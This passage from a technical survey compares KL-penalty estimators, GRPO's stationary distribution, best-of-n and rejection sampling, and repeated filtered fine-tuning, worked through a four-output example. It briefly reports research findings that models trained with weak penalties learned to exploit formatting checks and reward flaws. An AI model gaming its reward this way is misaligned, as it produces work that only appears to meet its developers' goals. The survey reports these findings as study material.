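Both equal KL(policy‖reference) when averaged over the policy's own samples, but they behave very differently on single responses. Suppose the policy in the four-output example has reached the graded-reward target at β = 0.5. C is now about twice as common as in the reference model, and D is less than a third as common.

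| | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | −0.04 | 0.36 | 0.76 | −1.24 | 0.115 |
| K3 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 0.115 |

K1 is positive for outputs that are more likely under the trained model than under the reference model, and negative for those that are less likely. K3 is never negative and usually varies less between samples, so many programmers prefer it.

The program can use either estimate in two places. It can subtract β times the estimate from the reward and treat the result as a fixed score, as early systems for training on human feedback did. Or it can put the estimate in the loss and differentiate it directly, as GRPO does. The choice matters because each option captures only one of the two ways a change in the weights affects the KL divergence. Differentiating the estimate in the loss captures the change in r for each response, and a penalty in the reward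 captures the change in how often the policy produces each response.

For K1, the change in r averages to zero because the policy's probabilities add up to 1. Putting K1 in the reward therefore gives the full intended gradient, while putting it in the loss only adds noise and gives no pull towards the reference model on average.

Putting K3 in the reward is worse. D is already too rare, but it has the highest K3 value in the table, so the penalty lowers its reward and pushes its probability down further. K1 in the reward would give D a bonus and raise its probability. K3 in the loss pulls the policy towards the reference model, but its average gradient is that of a forward KL, taken token by token along the text that the policy generates. Using either estimator in both the reward and the loss restores the intended gradient. All of this assumes that the samples come from the current policy.

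In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested these combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems. They used β between 0.05 and 1 and an algorithm that subtracts a baseline from the reward but does not rescale it.

| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in reward | as intended | stable |
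| K1 in loss | zero | often unstable |
| K3 in reward | partly in the wrong direction | partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in loss | forward KL, token by token | stable |

Of the two stable versions, K1 in the reward gave more accurate models. At β = 0.05, its average relative improvement over K3 in the loss was about 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions for Qwen, and about 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions for Llama. In a further test with Qwen, every combination with the intended gradient outperformed K3 in the loss.

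This is good evidence for K1 in the reward as a default, but weaker evidence that a penalty helps at all. Among the stable versions, a larger β made the results worse, and in a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training without a penalty did best. The comparison also concerns accuracy, not variety. Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the reward left the policy with lower entropy, meaning it spread its probability less evenly. They could not explain the gap in accuracy.

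The penalty was more useful when the samples were out of date. Large training runs often generate responses on some machines while others update the weights, so the responses come from an older policy. With delays of 5, 10 and 20 updates, training Qwen3-4B on an arithmetic game became unstable without a penalty, but either of the stable versions of the penalty prevented this at β = 0.005. Only experiments support this result, because none of the placements gives the exact gradient when the samples are out of date.

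### The distribution that GRPO settles on

DeepSeek used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) to train its R1 reasoning model. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and converts each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative advantages. The original version also includes the K3 estimator in the loss. Both the rescaling and the estimator change the distribution at which training stops.

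Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out the stationary policies, those that GRPO would leave unchanged if they also supplied the samples. They ignore clipping, the rule that limits how far one update can move a probability. Each stationary probability is the reference probability multiplied by

1 / (1 − (advantage − average advantage)/β)

where "advantage" means the response's expected advantage against a group drawn from the same policy. The Boltzmann target would have an exponential here. The new form appears because K3 in the loss acts like a penalty on KL(reference‖policy), and it resembles the multiplier that GX-Chen and colleagues found for that penalty.

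For a question with two answers and very large groups, Vojnovic and Yun solve the equation. Their solution also covers any number of outputs with a binary reward, because all passes share one multiplier and all failures share another:

s = [1 + 2β²s₀ + √(1 + 4β²s₀(1 − s₀))] / [2(1 + β²)]

The pass rate s is never lower than 1/(1 + β²), however poor the reference model is, provided that s₀ is above zero. In the running example:

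| | A | B | C | D | Mean graded reward | Pass rate | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, binary reward, β = 0.5 | 0.071 | 0.750 | 0.150 | 0.029 | 0.793 | 0.900 | 0.794 |
| GRPO, binary reward, β = 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.829 | 0.166 | 0.001 | 0.831 | 0.995 | 1.169 |

At β = 0.5, GRPO's pass rate is well above the Boltzmann target's 0.760. At β = 0.1 the order reverses, and GRPO fails about one time in 200 while the Boltzmann target fails about one time in 9,400. The same β therefore has different effects in the two methods. Group size also changes the target, although it looks like a setting that only affects compute. With groups of two, Vojnovic and Yun's formula gives a pass rate of 0.71 at β = 0.5. B remains five times as common as C throughout.

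Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studies a version that keeps GRPO's rescaled rewards but has an exact KL(policy‖reference) penalty. In each round, the policy moves to the best distribution given the previous round's pass rate, p. The new log-odds of passing are

reference log-odds + 1/(β√(p(1 − p) + ε))

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This is Dymetman's formula with β multiplied by the standard deviation of the reward. As the policy improves, nearly all its samples pass, the standard deviation shrinks and the penalty weakens. With β = 0.5 and a very small ε, the pass rate in the four-output example goes from 0.30 to 0.97 in one round and to 0.99998 in the next. Mroueh proves that the pass rate at the fixed point is always above the reference model's.

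In this example, K3 in the loss stops the pass rate at 0.90, although using it there is usually considered a mistake in GRPO because it isn't the penalty GRPO's designers described. An exact penalty combined with rescaled rewards has almost no restraining effect at the same β.

A developer who follows Shah and colleagues' advice and puts K1 in the reward has to decide whether to rescale the reward before or after subtracting K1. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that rescaling afterwards also multiplies the penalty by about 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate. This factor is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and 10 at 99%. The paper treats this as an error because the penalty's weight then varies between prompts and during training. For a single prompt, however, the optimum is still the Boltzmann target, because the reward and the penalty are divided by the same number. The uneven weights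 matter when the network lacks the capacity to reach the optimum for every prompt at once.

Without the penalty, GRPO's objective doesn't favour any passing output over another. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that for one prompt, when a group contains both passes and failures, GRPO's average update points in the same direction as ordinary reward maximisation and differs only in size. The final mixture of B and C therefore depends on the path training took.

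### Recipes that keep or drop the penalty

Training recipes from 2025 and 2026 differ on whether to keep the KL penalty. DeepSeek-R1 kept GRPO's K3 term in the loss. DAPO, an open-source system from 2025 that became a common baseline, dropped it, as did GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Shah and colleagues report that DAPO dropped it so that the model could explore further from where it started and the training machines wouldn't have to hold a second copy of the network in memory. Dymetman adds that critics of the penalty consider it too conservative for long chains of reasoning, where a good policy's output may need to be very different from the base model's. Prime-RL, a training library, seems to have removed its KL loss term altogether.

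Dropping the KL penalty is easiest to justify when the verifier is reliable and the samples are fresh. A verifier that checks a final answer is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so there is less need to keep the policy near familiar text. But binary rewards can still be exploited. Mroueh cites earlier work in which models with a weak KL penalty learned to exploit verifiable formatting constraints.

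Sparse rewards are another reason to keep some penalty. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that, in small models trained from scratch, GRPO without a penalty collapsed when the reward came only at the end of a task, with error rising during training. The paper's GRPO baseline therefore used β = 0.04. There was no pretrained model to stay close to, so the penalty measured divergence from the policy that had generated the latest samples. The paper's language-model runs on school mathematics problems used β = 0.001.

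Zhang et al. (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, kept a KL term with a corrected gradient and updated the reference model during training. Their method scored up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO on AIME, a mathematics competition. They also changed how the algorithm handles old samples and clips its updates, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from the KL term. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, argue that the usual penalty holds the policy too close to the reference model, but that neither removing it nor reversing its direction works well. They say these alternatives lead to reward hacking, in which the model exploits flaws in the reward, and to probability on unwanted outputs.

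Updating the reference model is a compromise between keeping the penalty and dropping it. If the policy reaches the Boltzmann target and then becomes the new reference model, the next round multiplies each output's probability by exp(reward/β) again and renormalises. After k rounds, the policy matches the target for the original reference model with β/k in place of β. In the four-output example with a binary reward and β = 0.5, the pass rate would be 0.76 after one round, 0.96 after two and 0.994 after three. The penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round, but only the number of rounds limits its total distance from the original model.

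## Filtering and best-of-n selection at sampling time

A developer can also leave the weights unchanged, sample several outputs from the reference model and choose among them. The reference model and the selection rule then determine the output distribution, so it does not depend on how close a training run gets to its target. However, every response requires extra samples, whereas training is done only once.

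### What a pass/fail filter returns

The simplest rule is to keep drawing until an output passes. Let s₀ be the reference model's pass rate and p(y) the reference probability of a passing output y. The filter returns y on the first draw with probability p(y), on the second with probability (1 − s₀)p(y), on the third with probability (1 − s₀)²p(y), and so on. These probabilities add up to p(y)/s₀, which is the probability of y under the filtered model. In the four-output example, B has probability 0.833 and C has probability 0.167, and the mean reward is 0.833.

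Filtering makes every passing output 1/s₀ times as likely, so the KL divergence from the reference model is −ln s₀, or 1.204 nats here. The filter needs 1/s₀ draws on average, or 3.33, so the divergence is the natural logarithm of the average number of draws. At a pass rate of 1%, the filter needs 100 draws on average and the divergence is 4.6 nats.

Dymetman's result that no other fully passing distribution is as close to the reference model takes one line to prove. Let q be any distribution whose outputs all pass. On passing outputs, p(y) equals s₀ times the filtered model's probability, so

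KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖filtered model) − ln s₀

The last term does not depend on q. The other term is zero when q is the filtered model and positive otherwise.

"Closest" can be misleading, though. A makes up half of the reference model's outputs and has a reward of 0.6, but the filter removes it entirely, just as it removes D, which has a reward of 0. A developer who thinks A is acceptable has to lower the threshold. At a threshold of 0.6, the filter returns A 62.5% of the time, B 31.25% and C 6.25%. The divergence falls to 0.223 nats and the mean reward to 0.69.

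Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, call this procedure "rewind-and-repeat" and show how to estimate its divergence by counting draws. If the filter stops at draw M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), or zero when M is 1. The expected value of this sum is exactly −ln s₀, so averaging the sums across responses estimates the divergence without requiring any output's probability.

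The average pass rate across prompts is a poor guide to how many draws a filter needs. Suppose the reference model passes half the time on half of the prompts and 1% of the time on the rest. The filter then needs an average of 51 draws per response, because the easier prompts take 2 draws on average and the harder ones take 100. Dividing one by the overall pass rate of 25.5% gives only about four. On a prompt the model never solves, the filter would run forever, so a working system needs a limit on the number of draws and a rule for what to return when none passes.

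### Accepting outputs in proportion to their reward

Rejection sampling can also produce the Boltzmann target exactly. The sampler plays the part of the judge in the Bayesian reading and accepts an output with probability

exp((r − r_max)/β)

where r_max is the highest reward of any output. Otherwise it draws again.

Liu and colleagues prove that the overall acceptance rate is the average of this expression under the reference model. For the judge, the rate is 47% at β = 0.5, or 2.1 draws per accepted output on average, and 9% at β = 0.1, or 10.8 draws. At β = 0.1, the sampler accepts every C output but only 13.5% of B outputs and 1.8% of A outputs. As β approaches zero, it accepts only C outputs, which takes 20 draws on average.

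The filter and the Boltzmann sampler both reject outputs, but their acceptance rules differ. With a binary reward, the Boltzmann sampler accepts every pass and accepts a failure with probability exp(−1/β). This probability is 13.5% at β = 0.5 and about one in 22,000 at β = 0.1, which makes the sampler almost identical to the pass/fail filter at the lower value.

With graded rewards, the Boltzmann target with the same divergence as the filter, 1.204 nats (β ≈ 0.103), has a mean reward of 0.883, compared with 0.833 for the filter, but sampling it takes an average of 10.4 draws instead of 3.33. Raising β to about 0.28 reduces the average to 3.33 draws, but lowers the mean reward to 0.737, below the filter's.

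The average number of draws in exact rejection sampling is the largest ratio of an output's target probability to its reference probability. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over outputs drawn from the target, so the average number of draws is at least exp(KL). The two are equal only when the ratio is the same for every output the target can produce. The filter meets this condition, so it needs the fewest draws possible for its KL divergence, while the Boltzmann target needs more. Because the minimum number of draws grows exponentially with the KL divergence, exact sampling is practical only for targets near the reference model. A target 10 nats away needs at least 22,000 draws per response on average.

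Nobody knows r_max for a learned reward model, so Liu and colleagues estimate it as the highest reward among 64 responses. If the estimate is too high, the sampler is still exact but needs more draws. Using 1.5 instead of 1.0 at β = 0.1 multiplies the number of draws by 148. If the estimate is too low, the output distribution changes. About 4% of 64-output batches contain no C, and a sampler using such a batch would take 0.8 as the maximum. It would then accept B and C every time, and at β = 0.1 C would make up 14% of the accepted outputs instead of 54%.

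### The best-of-n distribution

The distribution of best-of-n outputs follows from F, the probability that a single draw scores no higher than a given output. All n draws score no higher with probability Fⁿ. In the example, F is 0.20 for D, 0.70 for A, 0.95 for B and 1 for C. Best-of-four returns B when all four draws score at most 0.8 but not all of them score at most 0.6:

0.95⁴ − 0.70⁴ = 0.8145 − 0.2401 = 0.574

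In the general rule stated by Beirami and colleagues, best-of-n selects an output with probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the probability that a single sample scores no higher than that output and G is the probability that it scores strictly lower. They assume that no two different outputs have the same reward, but the same output can be drawn more than once, as often happens here.

| | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | Pass rate | KL from reference (nats) | Draws |
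|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 0 | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.833 | 1 | 1.204 | 3.33 on average |
| Best-of-4 | 0.239 | 0.574 | 0.185 | 0.002 | 0.788 | 0.760 | 0.537 | 4 |
| Best-of-9 | 0.040 | 0.590 | 0.370 | <0.0001 | 0.866 | 0.960 | 1.145 | 9 |

Four draws include neither B nor C almost a quarter of the time, and best-of-four then returns A. Best-of-nine has a higher mean reward than the filter and a smaller divergence, but it uses nearly three times as many draws and still returns a failing output 4% of the time. Beirami and colleagues also find that best-of-n gives better results for a given divergence, while the filter raises the reward more for a given amount of computation.

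### The divergence formula and the win rate

Many papers report the divergence of best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) derives this formula. The derivation assumes that each output is so improbable that no two draws are ever equal, and that no two outputs tie on reward. The percentile U of a random draw's reward is then uniform between 0 and 1, and best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at percentile U by nUⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(nUⁿ⁻¹) over best-of-n outputs, which is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log U). That average is −1/n, which gives the formula.

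Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound when individual outputs have appreciable probability. For best-of-four it gives 0.636 nats, while the actual divergence is 0.537. The formula gives too high a value here because A fills every percentile from 20 to 70. The derivation includes the shift in probability from the 21st percentile to the 69th, but both percentiles are A, so this shift doesn't change the output distribution.

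The formula's error can be arbitrarily large. In the simplest example, two outputs are equally likely and one is better. As n grows, best-of-n approaches the policy that always returns the better output, whose divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, but the formula's value keeps growing. In the four-output example, the divergence can never exceed ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, because best-of-n can at most return C every time. Ties for the highest score reduce the divergence further. With very large n, best-of-n samples from the reference distribution restricted to the top-scoring outputs, so it changes the distribution only a little when the reward gives many outputs its highest score.

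The formula is usually accurate enough for long responses. Beirami and colleagues show that its error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. With 16 draws and no response more likely than one in a million, the error is below 0.0005 nats. The formula can be less accurate for short factual answers, where a few responses hold most of the probability. When Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 9B IT, an open model from Google, on prompts including "What is the capital of France?", the formula gave values that were clearly too high even at around 20 draws.

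As a replacement, they propose an estimate based on ε, the reference probability of the response that best-of-n returned:

(1 − ε)ⁿ [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] log([1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε)

When nε is small, the new formula is close to the old one. When nε is large, it is close to log(1/ε), the divergence of a policy that always returns that response. For best-of-four in the example, it averages 0.592 nats, which removes a little under half of the error. They conjecture that the formula's average is never below the true divergence. They have not proved this, but they found no counterexample in tens of thousands of random numerical tests.

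Older papers that compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning by plotting reward against divergence often use the formula to calculate best-of-n's divergence, and so overstate it. Their curves therefore understate the reward best-of-n achieves at a given divergence, yet best-of-n still matched or outperformed KL-regularised training in several of them.

A related measure is the win rate, the probability that a best-of-n output scores higher than a single draw from the reference model, counting a tie as half a win. The comparison involves n + 1 draws, n for best-of-n and one for the reference model. If all the rewards are different, each draw is equally likely to score highest, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1). Beirami and colleagues prove that this is also an upper bound. For best-of-four the bound is 0.80, and the actual win rate in the example is 0.762. As n grows, the win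 rate approaches 0.975 instead of 1, because one reference draw in twenty is C, which ties and so counts as half a win.

### When best-of-n matches the Boltzmann target

With a binary reward, the output distribution of best-of-n is a Boltzmann target. Best-of-n returns a passing output unless all n draws fail, so its pass rate is 1 − (1 − s₀)ⁿ. If the sampler breaks ties at random, passing outputs keep their reference odds relative to each other, and so do failing ones. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of every passing output by one factor and that of every failing output by another, as the Boltzmann target does. Dymetman's pass-rate formula gives the corresponding β. In the example, best-of-four with the binary reward has a pass rate of 0.760, which corresponds to β = 0.50. The sampler can stop at the first pass without changing the distribution, which reduces the average number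 of draws from four to 2.5.

This equivalence holds separately for each prompt, because the β that matches a given n depends on how often the reference model passes. Four draws correspond to β = 0.71 on a prompt that the reference model passes 1% of the time and to β = 0.37 on one it passes half the time. A training run with a single β therefore cannot match a sampler with a single n on both easy and hard prompts.

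For graded rewards, exact agreement is rare. If ties never happen, best-of-n multiplies reference probabilities by Fⁿ⁻¹, up to a constant, and the Boltzmann target multiplies them by exp(r/β). The two agree only if

F = exp((r − r_max)/((n − 1)β))

for rewards up to r_max. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient when the rewards are distinct and n is at least 2. It requires rewards to become more common all the way up to the maximum and then stop. A reward model whose best scores are rare, as they usually are, does not fit.

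In a discrete version with d equally likely outputs whose rewards follow the same pattern, the two distributions no longer agree exactly, but for n of at least 4 the divergence between them shrinks in proportion to 1/d².

Approximate agreement is more common, because a distribution that earns nearly as much reward as the Boltzmann target at the same divergence from the reference model must be close to the target. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) show in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that if a policy diverges no more from the reference model than the target does, and its mean reward is lower by ε, then KL(policy‖target) is at most ε/β.

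Best-of-four in the example has a divergence of 0.537 nats. The Boltzmann target with the same divergence has β ≈ 0.176 and a mean reward of 0.795, only 0.007 higher than best-of-four's. The divergence between the two is 0.007/0.176, or 0.04 nats. The two distributions still differ visibly. Best-of-four returns B 57% of the time and C 19%, compared with 44% and 27% for the target.

That closeness depends on the rewards of A, B and C being evenly spaced. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with uneven spacing. Three outputs have reference probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-four strongly favours the middle output over the worst one because it ranks higher, although their rewards differ little. Its mean reward is 0.239 at a divergence of 0.425 nats, while the Boltzmann target reaches 0.318 at the same divergence.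 In the paper's calculations, best-of-n gets close to the frontier only at about 50 draws, when it returns the top output nearly every time.

Yang and colleagues also prove a result about long outputs, under strong assumptions. The model draws each of m tokens independently from the same distribution. The reward is the sum of a fixed score for each token, and the number of samples, n, is exp(mδ), where δ is the divergence allowed per token. As m grows, KL(best-of-n‖Boltzmann target) divided by m goes to zero.

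The argument starts from the probability that a randomly sampled response of m tokens has token frequencies close to some distribution φ. This probability is roughly exp(−m KL(φ‖p)), where p is now the distribution of a single token. A batch of exp(mδ) responses is therefore just large enough to include token frequencies up to δ nats from p. Best-of-n picks the response with the highest reward in the batch, which amounts to maximising reward within a fixed divergence from p. The Boltzmann target is the solution to the same problem.

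The two distributions are "asymptotically equivalent" only in the sense that the divergence per token between them goes to zero as the response length m grows. The total divergence can still increase. If it grew as the square root of m, it would be 100 nats at 10,000 tokens. The required number of samples grows exponentially with length. At 0.01 nats per token, a response of 1,000 tokens needs about 22,000 samples, and one of 2,000 tokens needs nearly 500 million.

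Another difference is that, under these assumptions, tokens are independent in the Boltzmann target but not in the best-of-n distribution. In one of the paper's examples, with two-token outputs and best-of-two, each token is the highest-scoring one 33.4% of the time. Both are the highest-scoring one 7.8% of the time, compared with the 11.2% expected if the tokens were independent.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar drop the least realistic assumption, that tokens are independent, and let each token depend on a fixed number of previous tokens through a Markov chain that can eventually reach every state and doesn't cycle. The reward is a sum of terms that each depend on two neighbouring states of the chain. With exp(mδ) samples, the divergence per token again goes to zero. The result covers rewards such as a penalty for repeating words, but not a reward for reaching the right answer, which isn't a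 sum of such local terms.

Small simulations give more encouraging results than the theorems. Yang and colleagues generated random reference distributions and rewards. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, KL(best-of-n‖Boltzmann target) stayed at or below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000, and with fewer than 10 outputs it stayed below 0.5 nats. However, real reward models might produce awkward patterns like the one in the three-output example, which random rewards are unlikely to follow.

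### Soft best-of-n

Best-of-n has only one parameter, n, and uses only the ranking of the rewards. Soft best-of-n draws n outputs and selects output i with probability proportional to exp(rᵢ/β), where rᵢ is its reward. It approaches ordinary best-of-n as β shrinks to zero and a single draw from the reference model as β grows. With β fixed, its distribution converges to the Boltzmann target as n grows. *Q-Probe* (2024) had already used this rule with scores from a learned probe and proved the same limit. It presents the method as an approximation to rejection sampling with a fixed number of draws, which can run in parallel.

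*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* adds a guarantee for finite n:

KL(target‖soft best-of-n) ≤ log(1 + V/n)

Here V is the variance of exp(r/β) under the reference model divided by the square of its mean. The proof assumes a finite set of outputs and independent draws. V depends heavily on β. In the example it is 0.21 at β = 0.5 and 5.3 at β = 0.1, so a guarantee of about 0.05 nats requires four draws at β = 0.5 and 100 at β = 0.1.

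At β = 0.1, soft best-of-four is far from its target:

| | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | Pass rate | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-4, β = 0.1 | 0.335 | 0.497 | 0.165 | 0.002 | 0.764 | 0.663 | 0.396 |
| Boltzmann target, β = 0.1 | 0.098 | 0.364 | 0.538 | 0.0001 | 0.888 | 0.901 | 1.25 |

No selection rule could do much better for C with four draws, because only 18.5% of batches contain it.

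For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper also gives a bound, sinh²(1/(2β))/n, that can be computed without knowing the reward distribution. This bound is much looser. At β = 0.1, it guarantees 0.05 nats only with more than 100,000 draws, compared with 100 for the other bound.

The paper also claims that the 1/n rate cannot be improved, but the two-output example it gives as support does not show this. If half of the reference outputs pass and β is 0.91, a pass has three times the weight of a failure, and the target's pass rate is 0.75. Soft best-of-n has a pass rate of 0.694 with four draws and 0.724 with eight, so doubling the draws roughly halves the error. KL divergence grows with the square of a small error, so it falls faster, from 0.0077 to 0.0017 nats. The bound of order 1/n is valid, but for large n the divergence falls roughly as 1/n².

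*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) gives a new bound on the divergence of soft best-of-n from the reference model. An earlier bound used only n and the range of the rewards, and for large n it approached the highest reward divided by β. In the example, at β = 0.1, that limit is 10 nats, although the target's divergence from the reference model is only 1.25 nats. The new bound accounts for how common high-reward outputs are, and it exceeds the target's divergence by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

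*ExpBoN* converges much faster by slightly changing the selection rule. It adds a random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1 to each candidate's r/β, and returns the candidate with the highest total. The random number exceeds a gap g with probability exp(−g), so a candidate's total reaches r_max/β with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), which is the acceptance probability in exact rejection sampling. Whenever at least one candidate's total reaches r_max/β, the output follows the Boltzmann target exactly.

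ExpBoN is therefore equivalent to a rejection sampler that stops after n draws and, if it has accepted none of them, returns the one with the highest total. The probability of using this fallback is (1 − acceptance rate)ⁿ, which shrinks geometrically as n grows. In the three-output example above, it is 8% for four draws at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1 it is 68% for four draws and 0.8% for 50. With β = 0.5 and ten draws, KL(target‖ExpBoN) is 0.0004 nats, and the equivalent figure for soft best-of-n is 0.0062. The selection rule doesn't use r_max, so the developer doesn't have to estimate it.

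The paper tests the rule in a system where a small model proposes candidate reasoning steps, and a larger model and a reward model score them. Given an upper limit on the scores, the system can accept a candidate from the first batch and skip scoring the rest without changing the distribution. The system gets this limit by capping how much the larger model's probabilities can raise a score, which shifts the target slightly. With Qwen2.5-Math models on three sets of mathematics and science questions, this saved an estimated 14% of computation with two candidates per step and 39% with sixteen. With Qwen3 models and sixteen candidates, it saved 45%. Average accuracy stayed within 0.8 percentage points of the same system with soft best-of-n.

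## Fine-tuning on accepted outputs, once and in rounds

Filtered fine-tuning moves the filter from sampling time into training. The developer samples outputs from a model, keeps those that pass the filter and trains the model on them. Training uses the usual supervised objective, maximum likelihood, which raises the log-probability of the training examples. The developer can stop after one round or repeat the process with the new model.

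The early versions date from 2022 and 2023. STaR generated one response per problem by always choosing the most likely next token, and restarted each round from the original pretrained model. For difficult problems, it put the correct answer in the prompt and asked for reasoning that led to it. RAFT, as Xiong and colleagues describe it, samples several responses per prompt and continues from the current model. ReST and rejection-sampling fine-tuning belong to the same family. *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on autonomous agents, says that these methods limit divergence from the starting model only implicitly, through the number of training rounds.

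### What one round aims at

If the samples come from the reference model, the accepted ones follow the filtered model. The training loss is then the average of −log policy(y) over outputs y drawn from the filtered model, and it splits into two parts:

loss = KL(filtered model‖policy) + entropy of the filtered model

Lambert gives this derivation for supervised fine-tuning on any dataset. The filtered model's entropy does not depend on the policy, so one round minimises the forward KL to the filtered model. In the four-output example, the reference model starts with a loss of 1.655 nats. Training can remove the 1.204 nats that are divergence. The other 0.451 nats are entropy, and they remain even in a perfect fit because the filtered model produces both B and C.

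The loss does not include failed outputs, so A and D lose probability only because B and C gain it. This works well if the network can adjust the four probabilities independently. Suppose, though, that it cannot separate A from B, so that A is always twice as likely as B. Raising B then raises A as well. The best fit gives A 0.556, B 0.278 and C 0.167, for a pass rate of only 44%. The failed output A keeps more than half the probability because forward KL heavily penalises giving B too little.

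KL-regularised training of the same network has the opposite result. With the binary reward and β = 0.1, its optimum gives C 98% of the probability and B less than 1%, for a pass rate of 98.7%. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) describe this trade-off in general terms. They argue that reinforcement learning loses diversity because of the divergence it minimises rather than its target, and they train with divergences between the two extremes.

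### Repeating the cycle

If the reward is binary and the first round fits the distribution of accepted outputs perfectly, a second round changes nothing, because every output already passes the filter. In practice, the first round leaves some failures, so a second can help. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) adds that training on successes alone keeps the model close to the distribution the samples came from, which limits progress until the developer draws new samples.

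Repetition also changes the outcome for the network that cannot separate A from B. Each round of filtering keeps every C but only a third of the combined output of A and B, so the odds of C against the other two triple. The pass rate goes from 44% to 58% to 76%, and in the limit the network produces only C. Although every round minimises a forward KL, the sequence ends at the same result as training with a weak reverse-KL penalty. Forward KL's covering behaviour keeps B from being dropped within a round, but the next round starts from the imperfect fit and makes no use of the original distribution.

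A finite sample can also miss an output entirely. C makes up one-sixth of accepted outputs, so the probability that eight accepted samples contain no C is (5/6)⁸, or about 23%. If the new model copies those samples exactly, later rounds can never recover C. A real network would still give C some probability, but perhaps too little for it to appear in the next batch.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) gives the average rate of this loss as 1/N of the remaining diversity per round, when each generation copies N samples from the last. Diversity here can mean the probability that two draws differ, which is 0.278 for the filtered model and averages 0.073 after ten rounds of eight samples each. Eventually only one output remains, B in five runs out of six and C in the other. C's share averaged over many runs never changes, so that average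 would not reveal the loss.

Keeping old data greatly slows the loss of diversity. If each new model fits all the samples collected so far, the expected diversity after ten rounds is 0.227 instead of 0.073, and even infinitely many rounds would remove only about 19% of the original diversity. In *CUA-Master* (2026), a recipe for agents that operate computers, each round of supervised training restarts from the same base checkpoint and uses all the verified runs collected so far. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recommends keeping a permanent core of human data, using larger sampling budgets, truncating unlikely tokens less, and tracking rare outputs from round to round.

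Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, measured the effect of repeated rounds on a real model by training Qwen3-4B to write small programs that transform strings, with an exact interpreter as the verifier. He trained each new generator only on that round's verified programs, to expose any collapse. Across four independent training runs, the share of easier tasks solved within eight attempts rose by an average of 7.2 percentage points from the first trained generator to the second, and by 1.9 points from the second to the third. On harder tasks, the gains were 5.1 and 2.8 points.

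With more attempts, the order of the models reversed. The figures below come from one of the runs and compare the generator before and after the two rounds of self-training:

| | Easier tasks, 8 attempts | Easier tasks, 64 attempts | Harder tasks, 8 attempts | Harder tasks, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The earlier generator did better at 64 attempts in all four runs. Over the same rounds, the training data became more varied, rising from 2.79 to 4.05 distinct correct programs per solved task, so varied training data did not guarantee wide coverage from the trained model. The experiment used one small model, one kind of task and two rounds, and it does not separate sampling loss from the effects of optimisation.

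Variety in the data still seems to matter. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) found that deliberately varied samples made better training data than independent draws, even when the independent draws included more correct answers.

### Raising the threshold

With graded rewards, the developer can raise the threshold from round to round. In the example, thresholds of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 remove D, then A, then B, leaving only C. With perfect fits, the result is the same as filtering once at 1.0, but it takes fewer draws. The three rounds need 1.25, 2.67 and 6 draws per accepted output, while filtering the reference model directly at 1.0 needs 20. Collecting 1,000 accepted outputs in every round takes about 9,900 draws, roughly half the 20,000 needed to collect 1,000 by filtering once. The saving would be much larger for an output that the reference model almost never produces.

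When the rule is to keep the highest-scoring of several samples, the standard for acceptance rises automatically with each round. The best of four outputs, each already the best of four, is the best of sixteen. C's probability is therefore 18.5% after one round of best-of-four, 56% after two, and 96% after three.

| | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | Pass rate | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
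| Filtered fine-tuning, exact fit, any number of rounds | 0 | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.833 | 1 | 1.204 |
| Exact fit to eight accepted samples without C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.800 | 1 | 1.386 |
| Network that cannot separate A from B, one round | 0.556 | 0.278 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.722 | 0.444 | 0.289 |
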